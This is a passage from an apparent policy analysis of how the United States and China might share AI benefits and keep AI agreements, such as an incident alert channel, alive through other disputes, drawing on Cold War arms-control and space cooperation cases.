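Being able to withdraw benefits helps the leader hold the recipient to its promises, but it gives the recipient no leverage over the leader. A small country may have to accept this, but China probably would not give up its own AI programme on those terms.

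### Bargains between equals

*Sharing the AI Windfall* concludes that the United States would have to share power as well as benefits if it wanted China to stop developing its most advanced AI. This could mean giving China technology that strengthens its security, or a say in how the leading systems are built and used. Dennis and colleagues also expect sharing with competitors to pose greater political and security difficulties than sharing with partners.

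Some benefits are easy to share with a rival because the giver gains too. The United States gives China data on objects in orbit, for example, because a collision would endanger everyone's satellites. AI that detects new epidemics could be shared for the same reason. But sharing such benefits gives a rival little reason to show restraint. China knows that the United States would probably keep warning it about collisions whatever China did about AI, since withholding the data would endanger American satellites too.

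In 2020, O'Keefe and several co-authors proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, such as those above 1 percent of the world's economic output. The promise costs a company little when it signs, because it will probably never earn that much. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extended Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race to let companies choose whether to sign, and found that they would often gain by doing so, particularly when the race was dangerous.

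In the same model, giving the loser a share of the prize can reduce the chance of disaster. Suppose the winner of a two-team race takes everything, so that losing is as bad for a team as a disaster. If the winner instead gives the loser a third of the prize, the loser gets half as much as the winner, which has the same effect as cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5. On the figures given earlier, the chance of disaster then falls from 67 to 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and from 50 percent to zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability.

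But the Windfall Clause is a promise by companies to give to good causes around the world, and it would not guarantee the Chinese government anything. An American president could also forbid the payments. Shares in American AI companies would give China a more direct claim, but Washington could seize them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, so Beijing knows that the safety of its assets abroad depends on its relations with the countries that hold them.

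If two rival countries ran a joint laboratory, neither would have the stronger system to itself. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which worked with Soviet scientists during the Cold War. The Multinational AGI Consortium, a more radical proposal from 2023, would have one international laboratory do all the most advanced AI work while its members banned such work elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests pooling resources so that countries can benefit from AI without paying for fully independent programmes.

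The comparison with CERN is weakest on secrecy. CERN publishes its results, and a member that leaves can't take the particle accelerator with it. A member of an AI laboratory could copy the model, leave, and continue alone. The two countries would also have to agree on where to put the computers, since the host could seize them. Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a more modest international collaboration to widen access to advanced AI, and warned that sharing AI's benefits can conflict with preventing the spread of dangerous technology. A joint laboratory protects each partner best against cheating by the other, but it requires both to share what they most want to keep from each other.

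The physicist Max Tegmark would avoid transfers. Replying to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars*, he called a contest to build AGI a "suicide race", because developers are closer to building it than to controlling it. He would have each country set safety standards in its own interest, develop AI tools that people can control, and hold back AGI until its makers can show it is safe. The United States and China would each keep the wealth and medicines their own tools produced, though each would still need to know that the other was not building AGI in secret.

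If this path gave each country half of the 100 in the first example, the leader would refuse, because it expects 57.2 from racing. It would accept half only if it put the chance of a disaster at about 29 percent or more, instead of 20. Tegmark thinks the chance is well above 29 percent, but Amodei's coalition makes sense only to people who think it is lower. The coalition also has a timing problem. If it raised the leader's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.95, the leader would then offer its rival at most 18.8. Racing today is worth the same amount to the rival, so a rival that expected the coalition would have no reason to wait for the offer.

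## Do agreements survive when rivals quarrel over other matters?

An AI agreement that benefits two rival governments could still collapse over an unrelated dispute. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. That same month, American and Russian astronauts continued to live and work together on the International Space Station, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukraine.

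### Linking issues and keeping them apart

Issue linkage means making progress on one matter depend on what happens on another. In the early 1970s Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's adviser, let Moscow know that arms control and trade would depend partly on Soviet conduct in Vietnam and the Middle East. Compartmentalisation is the opposite policy, in which governments keep cooperating on one matter while they quarrel over others.

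Linkage gives a government leverage, because it can threaten to withhold something its rival wants. It can also save a deal that would fail alone. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, a government that cheats gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round. If it values each round at only 0.4 times the one before, those later losses are worth 2 × 0.4/0.6 = 1.33 today, so it cheats. Suppose it also has a trade deal on which cheating would gain 3 at once and lose 6 in every later round. Those losses are worth 4 today, so it keeps that deal. If its rival would end both deals in response to cheating on either, cheating on both would gain 5 and lose 5.33, so the government keeps both.

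The drawback of linking deals is that they also fail together. Suppose an AI agreement on its own has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, and so a 77 percent chance of lasting five years. If it also ended whenever any of three other disputes flared up, each with a 10 percent chance per year, its chance of lasting five years would fall to 16 percent.

The rival may also refuse to give in to pressure. In 1974 Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. Moscow rejected the trade agreement in January 1975, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

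Compartmentalisation, or keeping one issue separate from other disputes, protects what both sides need even when relations are bad. For decades, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American and Russian negotiators kept nuclear arms control apart from other security issues because the weapons were uniquely destructive. But the side that chooses which issue to separate will probably choose one it cares about. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, complained in 2023 that Washington singled out the matters that interested it while "taking off the table other points" of equal importance to Russia. Beijing could make the same complaint if Washington asked to discuss AI accidents but not chips.

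### Agreements that lasted

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party had fired a machine gun over the heads of British men landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to make them, and each wanted to keep the other from putting military bases there.

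Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty sets territorial claims aside without settling them. No country gives up a claim by joining, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and nobody may make a new one. The treaty also bans military bases and nuclear explosions, and lets voting members inspect any station at any time. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964.

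Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, but both stayed in the Antarctic Treaty. The islands lie outside the area it covers. Leaving would have exposed each country's claim in Antarctica to challenge and gained it little, since nobody was making money there.

An AI agreement could copy part of the Antarctic Treaty by stating that participation changes neither side's position on Taiwan or export controls. Freezing the dispute itself would be much harder, because Washington rewrites its chip controls every few months, while countries could leave their Antarctic claims unchanged for decades without losing much.

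The hotline grew out of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when American and Soviet leaders waited hours for each other's messages. The following June they agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. Operators on both sides tested it every hour, so each side could check that the other answered, though not whether its messages were true.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow outlasted the Soviet Union, despite the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Cutting it would have saved almost nothing and left both governments less able to stop an accidental war. President Lyndon Johnson used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. He told the Soviet premier that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. A warning about a runaway AI system would have a similar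 purpose.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three wanted less radioactive fallout, which was turning up in milk and in children's teeth. They had hoped to ban underground tests too, but Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow would accept only three. The tests they did ban required no inspections, because each country could detect them from outside the others' borders with air samples, seismometers and satellites.

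Neither superpower left the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty when Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in 1968 or Afghanistan in 1979. A country that left would have freed its rival to resume the banned tests. Staying also restricted them little, because both kept testing underground, and each exploded more bombs after 1963 than before.

The partners in the International Space Station depend on each other physically. Russian engines provide much of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, and American solar panels supply power to the Russian section. In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. NASA had little choice, because from 2011 to 2020 only Russian spacecraft could carry its astronauts there.

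By 2022 the American company SpaceX could carry astronauts to the International Space Station, as Russian craft already did. Yet in July of that year, five months after Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, the American and Russian space agencies agreed to swap seats, so that someone trained on each country's section would still be aboard if either country's craft stopped flying. Controllers in Houston and Moscow can see immediately whether the other side is doing its part. The same war ended a European-Russian plan to send a rover to Mars in 2022, but the rover could wait on the ground, while the station needed a crew to run it.

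### Agreements that broke

President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and later to 2,250. Each side would have used satellites and other means of its own to count the other's launchers and bombers, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never held one.

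The Senate might have rejected the SALT II treaty even if the Soviet Union had not invaded Afghanistan. Many senators doubted that the United States could check Soviet compliance, particularly after it lost its listening posts in Iran in the revolution of 1979. After the invasion, both governments still said they would respect the treaty's limits informally, and they largely did so until 1986, when President Ronald Reagan abandoned the limits and accused Moscow of violations. Each side had reason to keep to the limits, because if it exceeded them, the other could too. Withholding ratification let Washington punish Moscow without giving up the limits on Soviet weapons.

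China's suspension of talks in 2022 was more abrupt. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan on 2 August. Three days later Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate, drugs, crime and illegal migration. Both countries wanted to limit global warming and avoid collisions between their forces, but Beijing lost little by leaving the talks. China could still set its own climate policy, and there was almost nothing to verify except whether officials met.

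Foreign minister Wang Yi had warned of this a year earlier, telling the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that an oasis of climate cooperation could not last if the rest of the relationship was a desert. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2022, but the military talks took much longer to resume, and senior commanders responsible for the Pacific did not speak until September 2024. By then, according to the Federation of American Scientists, China had also suspended talks on nuclear weapons because of arms sales to Taiwan and American trade restrictions.

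New START, in force from 2011, had much better checks. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. The two countries inspected each other's bases, exchanged data regularly and gave notice of movements. The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired*.

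In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the New START treaty. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that any future talks also cover British and French nuclear weapons. Russia stopped sending data and the United States did the same, so each knew less about the other's forces. Russia said it would still respect the treaty's limits. American officials, who had to rely on their own intelligence, later judged that Russia had not exceeded them on a large scale, though it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024.

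Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Trump wanted a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. His officials wanted it to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and address China's growing arsenal, but China refused to join the negotiations. A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that his country would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did.

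No talks on a replacement followed. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, the three presidents announced a nuclear dialogue with no timetable, and their declaration did not mention a treaty, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Ryabkov told reporters the next day that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, with or without China, according to Kommersant. He added that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone.

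The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both countries' deployed arsenals could nearly double if they loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers could carry. It considers this very unlikely, but expects planners on both sides to assume the worst now that the two countries no longer exchange data.

### What the survivors have in common

The seven cases suggest that agreements last when the country that leaves would suffer for it:

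| | What would leaving cost the country that left? | Does it limit military power? | Is there a working-level routine? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Antarctic Treaty** | Protection for its claim | Only in Antarctica | Regular meetings and inspections | Lasted |
| **Hotline** | A way to stop an accidental war | No | Hourly tests | Lasted |
| **Test ban** | Its rival could test too | Somewhat | No standing body | Lasted |
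| **Space station** | Control of a crewed spacecraft | No | Daily joint operation | Lasted |
| **SALT II** | Its rival could build more | Yes | A standing commission | Never ratified, but both largely kept the limits until 1986 |
| **US-China talks, 2022** | Very little | No | Occasional meetings | China suspended them for between three months and two years |
| **New START** | Its rival could deploy more, with less warning | Yes | A standing commission | Russia suspended it, and it expired |

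A government that wants to protest looks for something to withdraw that its rival will miss more than it will. The 2022 talks suited this purpose because Washington had often asked for them. Similarly, when Putin suspended New START, he withdrew the data that American officials valued, while the limits that served both sides stayed in place until the treaty expired.

Agreements of little military value also tend to survive, though the climate talks did not. The two treaties that limited the main nuclear forces did worst, probably because each side feared the other would gain an advantage and because legislators could attack the treaties as concessions to an enemy.

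Having a working-level body is a weaker guide to whether an agreement will survive. Officials who meet regularly can solve small problems before ministers hear of them, as the staff of the smallpox campaign did, but commissions set up for this purpose did not protect SALT II or New START from disputes over other matters. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea, and their officers kept holding annual reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American and Chinese officers began similar meetings in 1998, but these were among the talks that Beijing cancelled in 2022.

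The Soviet navy operated around the world and needed the rules as much as the American navy did. But many American-Chinese encounters happen close to China, and Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, argued in 2023 that foreign forces could best avoid accidents by staying away. Chinese leaders may see rules that make such encounters safer as helping the American patrols they want to stop.

Seven cases are too few to establish any of this, and they are well known partly because of how they ended. A feature that has no effect on survival but happens to be present in four of the seven cases has a 1 in 35 chance of matching the four survivors exactly. Someone who tried twenty independent features of this kind would have about a 44 percent chance of finding at least one exact match.

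Governments also choose which agreements to sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states usually comply with treaties because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. The test ban fits this description, so the fact that it has lasted is weak evidence about whether an agreement to hold back powerful AI models would survive.

### How would the AI incident channel fare?

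The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 most resembles the hotline in purpose. It limits no weapons and doesn't need Senate approval. A country that left would miss warnings about accidents that could reach its own banks or power stations. But reports might reveal what a model could do, so the channel has more military value than a line for harmless technical notices.

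The United States and China may not depend equally on a channel for warning each other about AI accidents. If the most capable models, and so the worst accidents, are mainly American, China would receive more warnings than it gave and would lose more by leaving. But Beijing may disagree, because Washington proposed the channel. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the Treasury secretary announced the proposal after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. In 2022 Beijing suspended talks that Washington seemed to want more than Beijing did.

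The proposed AI incident alert system is only partly separate from other disputes between the US and China. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the September talks on the system. But the same officials also negotiate over tariffs, so a breakdown in trade talks could remove the people who know the most about the alert system.

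Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue without closing the channel, since Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists them as separate agreements. In a dispute over chips, Beijing might want to cancel a meeting in protest but still hear about an accident. Neither government has publicly reported using the channel.

A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test. In early 2026 Beijing privately warned that an American arms sale to the island could derail Trump's planned visit to China, according to a *Financial Times* report that Liang cites. The visit went ahead in May, with the sale still unapproved. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions cooperation on drugs and on returning illegal immigrants, two of the areas in which China suspended cooperation in 2022. Beijing could suspend this cooperation again, along with the AI channel.

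A government can also keep a hotline open but decline to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That call was less urgent than one about an AI agent spreading through a power network, which officials might have only minutes to stop.

Suppose a crisis is under way in 10 percent of months, and serious AI incidents are three times as likely in those months because both militaries are using their systems more. A channel that closed during every crisis would be open 90 percent of the time but closed for a quarter of the incidents, including those that each side was most likely to mistake for attacks.

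*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Regular practice alerts would help form that habit, as hourly tests did for the hotline. The two governments could also assign the AI channel to duty officers who have no part in trade or military talks, and promise in writing not to suspend it in protest. Beijing could break that promise in a Taiwan crisis, but it would have to shut down a working service that its own companies and power stations might rely on.
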